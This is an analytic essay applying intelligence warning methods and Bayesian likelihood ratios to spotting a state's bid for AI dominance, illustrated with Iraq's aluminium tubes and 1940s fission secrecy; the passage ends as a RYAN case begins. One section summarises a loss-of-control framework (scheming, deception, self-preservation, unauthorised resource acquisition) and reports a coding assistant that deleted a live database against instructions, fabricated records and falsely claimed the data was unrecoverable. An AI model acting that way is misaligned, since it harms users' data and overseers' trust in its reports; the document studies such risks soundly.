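# Indications and warning: telling a bid for dominance from ordinary AI progress

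## The problem and the method of intelligence warning

Intelligence services use indications and warning to judge whether a rival is preparing a hostile act. Analysts list in advance the steps such an act would require, watch for them, and alert decision-makers when the evidence warrants it. American services developed the method early in the Cold War, when Pearl Harbor was a recent memory and a surprise Soviet attack seemed possible. It has mostly concerned armies, because calling up reservists and moving ammunition takes time and leaves traces that analysts can look for.

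A newer worry is that a state might use artificial intelligence to gain a permanent advantage over its rivals. It could do this without moving troops, and much of the work would look like the ordinary business of technology companies. Warning analysts might not be able to tell the difference, and a government that misreads a rival may attack a harmless programme or ignore a dangerous one.

### Bids for dominance and ordinary progress

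A bid for dominance is a state's deliberate attempt to use AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep that position. Ordinary progress is AI development for commerce, science, safety, defence or industrial policy, without that aim. Because the two differ in purpose, a programme's size or ownership does not settle which it is. A vast military effort is ordinary progress if the state only wants to keep pace with its rivals, and a private company can be part of a bid if a government is steering it.

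Discussion of such bids centres on the frontier laboratories, which train the most capable AI models, and on two things they might produce. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them. The usual argument is that a sufficiently capable model could do much of the work of AI research. Its owner would then build the next model faster, and that model would speed up the research again, until a lead of a few months became too large for anyone to close. The state would meanwhile turn its lead into weapons, cyber operations or economic power.

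In its early stages, a state's bid for dominance looks like the work of any other serious developer. The state buys specialised chips, builds data centres, secures electricity, recruits scarce researchers and protects its results from theft. It also relies on internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of its own model for its own work, whether or not it releases the model. A laboratory would use internal deployment to automate its research, but also simply to save its programmers time. The bid diverges from ordinary development when officials decide what the capability is for, which they seldom do in public.

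Some analysts doubt that AI could yield a decisive strategic advantage. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that in earlier industrial revolutions power went much more to the countries that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, which took decades, than to the countries that led in inventing it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions adopt AI slowly, which limits how fast a better model can change anything. Nuclear weapons are another obstacle, since a rival with missiles on hidden submarines can still retaliate. The main open question is whether a lead in AI research would compound faster than rivals could copy it, and nobody has evidence that settles this.

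A government may still bid for dominance when it is unlikely to succeed. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a textbook that draws on about twenty-five years of warning work for the US government, discusses Egypt's attack on Israel in October 1973. Israeli analysts discounted the possibility of an attack because Egypt could not win. But President Sadat had judged, correctly, that even a military failure would bring the political result he wanted. Likewise, a government that believes the argument about compounding leads may act on it even if Ding is right.

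### How analysts make a warning list

Grabo, who wrote the original, classified version of her book in the early 1970s, insists on distinguishing indicators from indications, which outsiders tend to confuse. An indicator is a step that analysts decide in advance to watch for because an adversary is expected to take it, or might take it, before acting. An indication is evidence that the step has been taken. For example, "leading researchers stop publishing" is an indicator, and the discovery that a certain group of physicists has published nothing for a year is an indication. The evidence can be nearly anything, including a photograph, a diplomatic note or the absence of something normal.

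In her account, analysts draw on three sources when they compile a list. They know from logic and long precedent that any state must supply its forces, move or alert them, and issue the order before it attacks. They learn from the adversary's doctrine how that state would carry out these steps. The third source is the adversary's conduct in a recent crisis, which is as valuable as its doctrine but less often available, and is most useful if the crisis ended in fighting. American analysts refined their lists for the Soviet Union and its allies after watching the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. A crisis that subsides without fighting is less useful because some doubt always remains about which movements were preparations for war.

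For AI, two of these three sources provide almost nothing. There is no publicly known case of a state bidding for dominance through AI, so compilers have no past conduct to study, and there is no known doctrine for making such a bid. They must rely on logic and loose historical parallels, which are a poor basis for a list, so any list they produce is tentative.

A major war may involve only a small fraction of the steps on even a good indicator list, and intelligence collectors will notice fewer still. Compilers used to sort indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range, but they mostly stopped because lead times vary so widely. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been ready near the border since May, whereas the preparations for crushing the Hungarian revolt of 1956 took a few days. Compilers also removed some preparations with very long lead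 times from their lists. Grabo doubts, for instance, that the start of a large submarine-building programme has much bearing on whether a war is coming. Data centres seem to pose a similar problem as indicators of a bid for dominance, because they take years to plan and can serve almost any purpose.

In her experience, ticking off items on a list has never produced warning. She advised analysts to ask how often each item has happened in peacetime, including in crises that did not lead to war. States hardly ever carry out a full national mobilisation, or give field commanders authority over nuclear weapons, except in preparation for war, and she had little patience with colleagues who called all indicators ambiguous. Nobody has yet identified a step in AI development that is similarly rare except in preparation for a bid for dominance.

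### Signs that fit every hypothesis

Rarity matters because a sign can be consistent with a hostile plan and still be no evidence for it. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who wrote on the psychology of analysis for his colleagues from the late 1970s, built the procedure known as analysis of competing hypotheses around this point. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND Corporation study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, outlines the steps. The analyst lists a complete set of hypotheses, compares each piece of evidence with all of them, and concentrates on the evidence that counts against the weaker ones. Heuer gave the example of a fever, which shows a doctor that the patient is ill but is little help in deciding which illness it is.

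The evidence that the procedure improves judgement is thin. Artner and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in 2004 in which the procedure reduced confirmation bias (the habit of reading evidence as support for what one already believes) only among people without a professional intelligence background. In a 2000 study, a similar technique markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments and had little effect in the other. Critics also say the method is cumbersome and rests on many unstated assumptions. Whatever procedure the analyst uses, though, evidence that fits every hypothesis cannot help in choosing between them.

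Randolph Pherson, who wrote a handbook of such techniques with Heuer, applied the idea to warning lists. *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides from his firm, Pherson Associates, defines an indicator of an event as a set of observable facts that would be very unlikely to occur together without it. To validate a list, analysts draw a grid with rival scenarios across the top and proposed indicators down the side. In each cell, they rate how likely the indicator is to appear in that scenario, from highly likely to highly unlikely. They then move the most discriminating indicators to the top and drop those rated unlikely in few or no scenarios, including any that look sinister but are highly likely in every scenario.

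The slides also include warnings that lists go stale and that targets learn what the watchers are looking for and adapt. AI adds a further difficulty because the grid assumes mutually exclusive scenarios, and a bid for dominance does not exclude the profit motive. A government could pursue dominance through a company that is also trying to sell subscriptions. The analyst therefore has to compare a world where a bid exists alongside ordinary motives to a world with ordinary motives alone.

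### Bayes' rule

The comparison has an exact form. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, tells an analyst how far a new piece of evidence should shift a belief. In terms of odds it reads:

**odds of a bid after the sign = odds of a bid before the sign × likelihood ratio**

An indicator's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it if there is a bid, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none. A ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged. An indicator is diagnostic if its ratio is far from one, so seeing it, or not seeing it, should change the judgement.

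To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose an analyst starts by giving a 2 per cent chance that a certain state is making a bid, which is odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.02. The state's laboratories then tighten their security, which the analyst thinks is 90 per cent likely if there is a bid and 60 per cent likely if there is none. The analyst multiplies the odds by the ratio of these likelihoods, 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. The odds rise to about 0.03 and the probability only to about 3 per cent, even though the analyst strongly expected a state making a bid to tighten security.

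| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a bid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 2% |
| One common sign (0.9 against 0.6) | 1.5 | about 3% |
| Four such signs, independent of one another | about 5.1 | about 9% |
| Four such signs with one shared cause | barely above 1.5 | barely more than 3% |
| One rare sign (0.3 against 0.01) | 30 | about 38% |

The ratios for four common signs multiply to about five only if the signs are independent of one another, both when there is a bid and when there is not. Often they are not independent. A laboratory that suffers a theft may vet its staff, lock up its models, restrict visitors and stop publishing details, all within a month and for the same reason. Once the first of these has happened, the other three are nearly certain with or without a bid, so they add almost no evidence, and an analyst who counts them separately will overstate the case for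 a bid.

The rare sign has only a 30 per cent chance of appearing if there is a bid, but it almost never appears otherwise, so a single sighting raises the probability of a bid from 2 to 38 per cent. The result depends heavily on the starting probability. An analyst who began at 10 per cent would reach 77 per cent after the same sighting.

The absence of a sign is also evidence, and here the common sign is the more useful of the two. If a bid would bring tighter security nine times in ten, and security stays lax, the ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.4, and the estimate falls from 2 per cent to about 0.5. This holds only if the analyst would have known about tighter security. Grabo warns against confusing a true negative, a step that the adversary has demonstrably not taken, with a lack of information. If outsiders would notice tighter security only one time in ten, their failure to notice it lowers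 the estimate only from 2 per cent to 1.9.

Grabo described this procedure for warning analysts without the mathematics. She thought that judging items one at a time kept analysts from bending new evidence to fit old opinions. She also recognized that people who start with different odds end with different odds, that the inputs remain subjective, and that decimals make poor data seem better than they are. She cared little whether the result was 75 or 65 per cent. She valued the procedure mainly because it made people examine each indication and explain their disagreements.

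She observes that a service which reports every day that all is normal will usually be right, whatever it knows, because things are normal about 95 per cent of the time. Its accuracy comes mostly from the base rate, which is how often something happens in ordinary circumstances. Analysts have no base rate for bids for dominance through AI, but they can often find one for the signs of a bid. For example, they can count how many technology companies tighten security in an ordinary year. Analysts will therefore probably learn more by working on the bottom half of the likelihood ratio than by arguing about the prior.

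At 38 per cent, the analyst still thinks there is probably no bid. Whether to act then depends on how bad a false alarm (judging that there is a bid when there is none) would be compared with a missed warning (judging that there is none when there is one). Actual outcomes seldom fit these categories neatly, and Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that they lie on a spectrum from full success to complete failure.

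### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy about 60,000 tubes made of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminium alloy. The tubes were 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres across, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. CIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. If they were right, Iraq was rebuilding the nuclear weapons programme that inspectors had dismantled after the Gulf War of 1991.

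A centrifuge rotor has to be strong, light and very even, or it flies apart. The alloy was strong enough, which is why export rules restricted such tubes, but the dimensions were poorly suited to centrifuges. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy pointed out that the tubes were far narrower than the rotors Iraq had been working on before 1991, and that the walls were roughly three times too thick. Iraqi engineers could have machined the walls down, but with a good deal of trouble. A rocket body needs a tube that can contain burning propellant, and Iraq already made an 81-millimetre artillery rocket, copied from an Italian one, out of tubes of the same alloy and dimensions.

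The CIA replied that Iraq was specifying tolerances finer than any rocket needed, and Army analysts agreed. In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the joint assessment of the American agencies, most agencies judged that the tubes were meant for centrifuges. The Department of Energy disagreed about the tubes but accepted on other grounds that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed on both points, and noted that Iraq was buying the tubes in enormous quantities and making unusually little effort to hide it.

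The dissenters were right about the tubes. On 7 March 2003, two weeks before the invasion, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The US Senate's intelligence committee concluded in July 2004 that the information available before the war had supported the same conclusion. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, judged that year that Iraq's effort to make effective 81-millimetre rockets best explained the purchases, and it found no concerted attempt to restart the nuclear programme. A presidential commission on the intelligence failure agreed in March 2005 and severely criticised the Army's rocket analysts, who had called the alloy a poor choice for rockets even though an American rocket used it.

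The CIA's case dealt almost entirely with the numerator of the likelihood ratio. Its analysts showed at length that a centrifuge programme could use such tubes, but neglected how likely the order would be without one. A country with that rocket in production was quite likely to place such an order anyway, so the ratio was close to one. It may have been below one, since a centrifuge engineer would have asked for thinner walls and a secret programme would presumably have bought the tubes more discreetly.

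The suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had concealed a centrifuge programme before 1991 and any sensible analyst would have started from a higher prior for Iraq than for most countries. But once the prior included that history, letting it also influence the reading of the tubes counted it twice. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the official inquiries, found the same fault across the whole assessment of Iraq's weapons. The agencies did not realise that evidence consistent with their view was also consistent with other views.

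The episode also qualifies one of Grabo's lessons. In the crises she had worked on, a minority was usually right, and established experts were often the slowest to accept that something had changed. The minority was also right about the tubes, but it included the people who knew most about centrifuges.

### A warning framework for AI behaviour

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has already applied indications and warning to a different danger from AI, loss of control. This is a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or undo the results. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes seven indicators for it.

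- Scheming: covert pursuit of the wrong goals behind an appearance of obedience.
- Manipulation: singling out and exploiting vulnerable users or weakly supervised settings.
- Deception: systematically creating false beliefs in people.
- Self-preserving behaviour: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions or outside help beyond what the operators allow.
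- Goal misgeneralisation: competent pursuit of a goal that worked in training and does harm in new situations.
- Model and behaviour drift: gradual loss of good conduct over successive rounds of use.

The list comes with a scale of warning levels. At Level 0, nobody has observed any of these behaviours. At Level 1, they have been seen only in research and controlled tests. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 means consistent patterns across different deployments. At Level 4, incidents are widespread and have done measurable harm, and either three or more indicators appear together or there are signs of strategic concealment. At Level 5, control has fundamentally failed, harm is occurring at scale, and corrective measures no longer work.

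Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow from intelligence practice both the list drawn up in advance and the distinction between indicators and indications. They model their scale on public alert systems such as Britain's terrorism threat levels. Their indications include a 2025 case in which an AI coding assistant deleted a live database against explicit instructions, created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the data could not be restored. They take no formal position on the current level, although such an incident fits their description of Level 2. They concede that the danger may develop in ways nobody has listed, and that the systems may already be in wide use by Level 4.

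The framework's levels measure how widespread and serious the incidents are, but not how often a system that posed no such danger would behave the same way, so they don't supply the denominator of the likelihood ratio. More importantly, the framework can't show what a government intends, because it covers only the behaviour of AI systems and a state could make a bid for dominance with perfectly obedient AI.

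The two kinds of watching can still interfere with each other. A laboratory that found its own models at Level 3 would have good reason to tighten its security and postpone a release. A foreign analyst checking a list of indications of a bid for dominance would then record both steps, even though the laboratory took them out of caution.

### Indicators, benign explanations and ratings

Precaution of that sort is one of four benign explanations, the rival accounts that an analyst has to set against each indication.

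- **Commercial advantage.** A company acts to earn money or to get ahead of its competitors.
- **Safety or security precaution.** A developer or government acts to prevent accidents, misuse or theft.
- **Industrial policy.** A government wants a strong domestic industry or less dependence on foreign suppliers.
- **Shortage of resources.** The developer lacks the chips, electricity, staff or money to do anything else.

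The following cases test five suggested AI indicators against these explanations. The table lists each indicator, why it might accompany a bid for dominance, and the most obvious innocent explanations.

| Indicator | Why a bid might produce it | Benign explanations to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers stop publishing | To keep rivals from learning the results | Commercial advantage; precaution |
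| A government takes control of laboratories | To direct their work towards the state's aims | Industrial policy; precaution |
| A developer withholds its strongest models | To keep the capability for the state alone | Precaution; shortage |
| Laboratories tighten security | To stop rivals from copying the lead | Precaution; commercial advantage |
| Developers keep computing power for internal use | To speed up research at the expense of sales | Commercial advantage; shortage |

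Three historical cases come first because their outcomes are known. Nuclear fission between 1939 and 1942 is a test of the first indicator. A Soviet warning list of the early 1980s misled the service that compiled it. Russia's build-up around Ukraine in 2021 and 2022 introduces costly signals, because preparations on that scale would have been very expensive as a bluff. A costly signal is an act that shows a state's intent because a state with the opposite intent would lose too much by imitating it. Such signals can reassure as well as alarm. A state planning a bid for dominance would have much to lose by admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres, so admitting them is some evidence that a state is not planning one.

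Each case ends with a rating on three counts. The first two are the probability of the indication if there is a bid and its probability under the strongest benign explanation, meaning the one that makes the indication most likely in the circumstances. Comparing a bid with only that explanation usually understates the evidence for a bid, because the other innocent explanations would on average make the indication less likely. The comparison can overstate the evidence when several innocent causes act together.

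Both probabilities are given as high (above about two in three), medium, low (below about one in three) or very low (below about one in twenty). "Very low" is a separate band because the strongest result in the example above depends on the difference between 0.3 and 0.01, which a single "low" band would hide.

The third rating is visibility to outsiders, which is high, medium or low. Grabo recalls that in 1962 the Soviet Union assembled thousands of troops and whole missile regiments for Cuba without even a rumour reaching the West, and that only the sea crossing gave the operation away. An indicator can be highly diagnostic and still be useless to a foreign government that cannot observe it. All three ratings are the author's judgement, based on the evidence in each case, and a reader who weighs that evidence differently can substitute other values and recalculate the ratio.

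## Research that stops being published: nuclear fission, 1939–1942

In the spring of 1942 a Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and correctly concluded that the United States was secretly working on an atomic bomb. This is probably the best-known case of an outsider detecting a weapons programme from what its scientists no longer published, so it is a natural test of the first indicator in the table above. The case is less clear-cut than it is usually told, because the papers stopped in the summer of 1940, before the United States had a bomb programme.

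### How physicists stopped publishing

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, which releases a great deal of energy. Chemists in Berlin found in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons might split further nuclei in a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. He had persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret, and in 1935 had proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. The historian Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed what happened next from the physicists' letters and recollections.

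When Szilard raised the matter with Enrico Fermi at Columbia University early in 1939, Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality. By mid-March the two men and their colleagues had found that fission releases neutrons, by their estimate about two for each nucleus that splits. German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia as the group finished writing up the results. Fermi agreed to go along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold the papers.

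Szilard and his friends then tried to recruit every laboratory outside the dictatorships. Under their plan, authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but editors would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists agreed to support the plan, as did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts, and a group in Washington working on the same problem.

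Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to stop publishing. It had already published the news that fission releases neutrons, and its members did not believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They also needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

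After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany withheld work on fission and on anything else of possible military interest. American journals kept publishing almost as before. Szilard held back one of his papers in February 1940. Columbia persuaded a furious Fermi not to publish his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. The finding meant that graphite could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. German physicists later got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later called plutonium.

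The government left this to the physicists. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested they might censor themselves. Then, on 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley reporting the first step on Turner's route to plutonium. They had not connected their work with the fission problem. Scientists as far away as Britain protested its publication.

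Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already writing to journal editors, proposing that they send any paper on fission to his committee, which would clear the harmless ones and circulate the rest to a limited number of researchers. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. France was collapsing, and the editors agreed. Within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled everything Americans published on fission, without any government participation.

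### Flyorov's inference

Georgy Flyorov had a personal reason to check the American journals. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had announced in the *Physical Review* their discovery that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. The Soviet army called him up in 1941. That December he got leave to tell a group of academicians in Kazan that an atomic bomb was possible. They listened with interest but took no action.

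Early in 1942, while serving near Voronezh, he went through the foreign journals in the university library. He found no response to his discovery, no new papers on fission and nothing by the field's leading researchers. According to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, he concluded that both the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin in April. He also wrote to Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for science, that the first state to build a nuclear bomb could dictate its terms to the world.

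The evidence was strong because each thing he noticed ruled out a different innocent explanation.

The field had been open and busy. Turner's review in January 1940 covered about a hundred papers from the first year alone. As late as February 1941, a physicist in Kharkov could still rely mostly on research published abroad to argue for military work on uranium (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*). At that rate of publication, a year without papers could not be chance. Loss of interest was also an unlikely explanation, since physicists had not yet settled in public whether a chain reaction would work.

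The journals still arrived and still contained other physics, so a lost shipment or a failed publisher could not explain the missing fission papers. The physicists who had written about fission had also stopped publishing on any subject. A physicist who decides that fission is a dead end starts publishing on something else, such as cosmic rays. If the leading people in a field publish nothing at all, other work is taking up their time. The lack of any response to his own discovery pointed the same way, because at least one American laboratory would normally have rushed to check such a result.

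Each observation therefore lowered the bottom half of the likelihood ratio.

### What else could have emptied the journals

By 1942 physicists could have stopped publishing for many reasons other than work on a bomb. American physicists had been moving into war work since late 1940, when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened a large radar laboratory and staffed it mainly with nuclear physicists. McMillan left Berkeley for the laboratory that November, so anyone who took his disappearance from the journals as evidence of a bomb project would have been wrong.

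By the time Flyorov visited the library, the gap in American publications extended beyond fission. TIME magazine reported "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, which the National Academy of Sciences had announced openly, and noted that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice for lack of non-secret research. It also mentioned that atom-smashing work at the University of California had become secret. The gap was most informative in the year and a half before Pearl Harbor, when the United States was neutral and most of its physics was still being published. The gap in British publications was much less informative, because British scientists had been withholding everything of military interest since 1939.

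An American who applied Flyorov's reasoning to Soviet journals in early 1942 would have raised a false alarm. The pattern was much the same, with fission work gone and the best-known fission researchers missing, but there was no Soviet bomb project at the time. Igor Kurchatov, who later directed the project, had been at Sevastopol protecting warships from magnetic mines. His team demagnetised more than 50 vessels between late August and late October 1941, according to Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*. Flyorov was in the army, and their Leningrad institute had evacuated some of its staff to Kazan.

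The story has a bigger problem with timing. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that the United States set up the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, in the summer of 1940, about two years too early. President Roosevelt did not approve a serious effort to find out whether a bomb was feasible until October 1941, and the army took charge in the summer of 1942. American fission papers disappeared in 1940 because a group of scientists feared what Germany would do with their results. This was precaution, one of the four benign explanations. If Flyorov had visited the library in December 1940 and concluded that the American government was building a bomb, he would have been wrong, although American physicists did take the bomb seriously.

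The missing names were therefore better evidence of a programme than the missing papers. Scientists who withhold papers on one subject as a precaution can still teach, attend conferences and publish on other things, but a large secret project needs the scientists themselves. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist on the British bomb project, describes in his memoir *Bird of Passage* (1985) how he went through the lists of lecture courses that German universities still published in wartime. Most physicists were in their usual places teaching their usual subjects, and he correctly took this as a sign that Germany had no crash programme.

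Even someone who interpreted the names correctly would not have learned what the Americans wanted the bomb for. Many of those who worked on it feared that Hitler would get one first, and a programme started for that reason is not a bid for dominance.

### How much the letter mattered

Before Flyorov wrote to Stalin, Soviet intelligence had better evidence than he did. It had obtained the report of the MAUD Committee, which told the British government in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, says the source was almost certainly John Cairncross, a British civil servant and Soviet agent. Kovalchuk and colleagues date the first such intelligence to the autumn of 1941. On 28 September 1942 the Soviet leadership ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume work on uranium and report on whether a bomb was possible.

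Popular Russian accounts treat Flyorov's letters as the turning point, but the review of Holloway's book finds it unclear whether the letter to Stalin would have made a difference by itself. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit the intelligence reports with arousing the Kremlin's interest, and Kovalchuk and colleagues credit both intelligence and the opinions of several scientists. The order came five months after the letter to Stalin and about a year after the first reports, so the dates do not show which prompted it. The intelligence reports seem the more likely cause, because they contained an official British judgement that the bomb would work, while Flyorov could offer only an inference.

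The letter may still have had some value as a check on the reports. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, distrusted them. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), in an article on Holloway's research, quotes a KGB officer's recollection that Beria suspected the enemy of luring the Soviet Union into a huge waste of resources. British intelligence could have forged a report for that purpose, but it could hardly have arranged for dozens of American physicists to stop publishing for a year and a half, which would have seriously damaged their careers. Two kinds of evidence that an adversary would have to fake in quite different ways are more convincing together than two stolen documents. There is no sign that Beria reasoned this way, and he still had doubts after the decision to go ahead.

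### Publication at AI laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the comparison with AI in Situational Awareness, his 2024 essay series. He presented Szilard as a model and argued that American laboratories should guard their methods from China as the physicists eventually guarded theirs from Germany. He also observed that the field had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, and that the leading laboratories had since stopped publishing their advances.

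The AI laboratories gave ordinary reasons for withholding research. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 left out the model's size, design, hardware, training data and training method, and cited competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and made approval harder to get. Google had reason to publish less even without government instructions, because its researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI had built its products on it.

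An analyst watching for a gap in AI publications like the one Flyorov noticed in fission research has therefore probably missed the time when it would have been informative. Fission research closed within a few weeks, in a neutral country and for no commercial reason. AI laboratories closed gradually and for commercial reasons, and if the state later gives a different purpose to a company that already withholds its methods, what the company publishes will not noticeably change. The indicator is more useful where publication is still the norm, as with the Chinese developers that release their models' weights and describe how they trained them.

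Aschenbrenner's essays give another reason to take the commercial explanation seriously. He complained that the same laboratories barely checked the backgrounds of their staff, that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and that researchers discussed them at parties in San Francisco. He was campaigning for tighter security and may have exaggerated. But an organisation that keeps its methods out of journals and lets its staff discuss them socially is behaving like a company that wants a head start on its competitors, whereas a state project would presumably have restricted such talk first.

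Counting papers would also mislead. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not made public, as announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. That is a very large number of papers, but mathematicians can check the proofs without learning how OpenAI built the model. Breit's committee withheld research by subject, holding back what would have helped someone build a reactor or a bomb. An AI company can publish its model's findings in any subject and withhold only how it built the model. The release is slight evidence against a concealed bid, since a state hiding a lead would not want its laboratory to advertise one. The evidence is only slight because a company looking for customers and investors would advertise in any case.

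### Company secrecy and classified research

Legal classification would be a stronger sign than company secrecy, because it requires a government to act. A company can publish its own trade secret whenever it chooses, while someone who discloses classified information may go to prison.

American law is unusually strict about information on nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the special nuclear material they need, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Such data is called "born secret" because it is secret without any official classifying it, even if a physicist works out a bomb design alone at home. The government relied on the rule in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from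 printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

The rule has no counterpart for AI methods, though it could apply to an AI model's output if the model worked out how to build a nuclear weapon. In 2024 Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, test one of its models for this danger in a top-secret setting. This secrecy protects knowledge about bombs and has little to do with how anyone trains a model.

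The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers all technologies, but only through patents. If a defence agency believes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the inventor has never taken government money. Each order lasts up to a year, and agencies can renew it. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years. A laboratory that keeps its training methods as trade secrets does not apply for a patent on them, so the Patent Office cannot order it to keep them secret.

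Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, limits ordinary classification to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. A laboratory's own research would normally fall outside that limit, although work under a government contract could fall inside it.

It is unclear whether the government has classified any frontier laboratory's research methods. A secrecy order forbids the inventor to disclose the invention, and a classified contract may itself be secret, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that there are none. Outsiders would know about a new law that extended the "born secret" rule to AI, because Congress would have to pass it in public. Even so, its supporters would probably describe it as a precaution against theft or misuse, and they might well be sincere.

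### Patterns that would still be informative

The sign that Peierls looked for and did not find is more useful today than the gap in the journals. AI researchers leave many more public traces than physicists did in 1940. They post preprints, release code, speak at conferences, review papers, argue on social media and announce new jobs. A company protecting its methods has no reason to stop all of this, and some reason to encourage it, because well-known staff attract recruits. If twenty leading researchers stopped all of these activities within a few months, company secrecy would be a poor explanation.

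If leading AI researchers disappeared from public view, it would matter a good deal whether they came from one company or several. Researchers go quiet when they join a secretive start-up. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has revealed very little about its research. But competing companies have no commercial reason to hide their best researchers at the same time, so a simultaneous disappearance would suggest a common cause outside the companies. So would the withdrawal of papers that conferences had already accepted, or a sudden silence among university researchers, who have no product to protect and need publications to advance their careers.

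Researchers may all stop publishing for a shared reason other than a bid for dominance. They might agree among themselves, as in 1940, that a line of work had become too dangerous to publish. An analyst could recognise this case if they were still visibly working on other things. A secret government project meant only to keep pace with a rival would be harder to distinguish from a bid, since both would take researchers out of public view. The pattern is therefore better evidence that a secret state project exists than of what the project is for.

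| Indication | Probability if there is a bid | Probability under the strongest benign explanation | Visibility to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory stops publishing its methods | High | High (commercial advantage) | High |
| Leading researchers from rival laboratories disappear from all public work together | Medium | Low (precaution) | Medium |

The first row has a likelihood ratio close to one. In the second row, the probability under a bid is only medium because a careful state could let its researchers keep publishing minor work as cover. Visibility is medium because it takes months to tell an absence from an ordinary gap between papers, and someone has to be keeping a list of researchers' names.

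If medium means 0.5 and low means 0.1, the second pattern has a ratio of 5 and would raise an initial estimate of 2 per cent to about 9 per cent. If the probability of such disappearances without a bid were only 0.02, the ratio would be 25 and the estimate about 34 per cent. Analysts could narrow that range by checking several years of conference programmes and preprints to count how often groups of prominent researchers stop appearing for ordinary reasons.

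## A warning list that misled: the Soviet Operation RYAN, 1981–1984

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of his officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence would jointly watch for the preparations in an operation called RYAN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Unlike Flyorov, who had reasoned from a gap in a scientific literature he knew well, RYAN's officers looked for many kinds of signs in countries their superiors understood rather poorly. The United States had no plan for the attack they were trying to detect.

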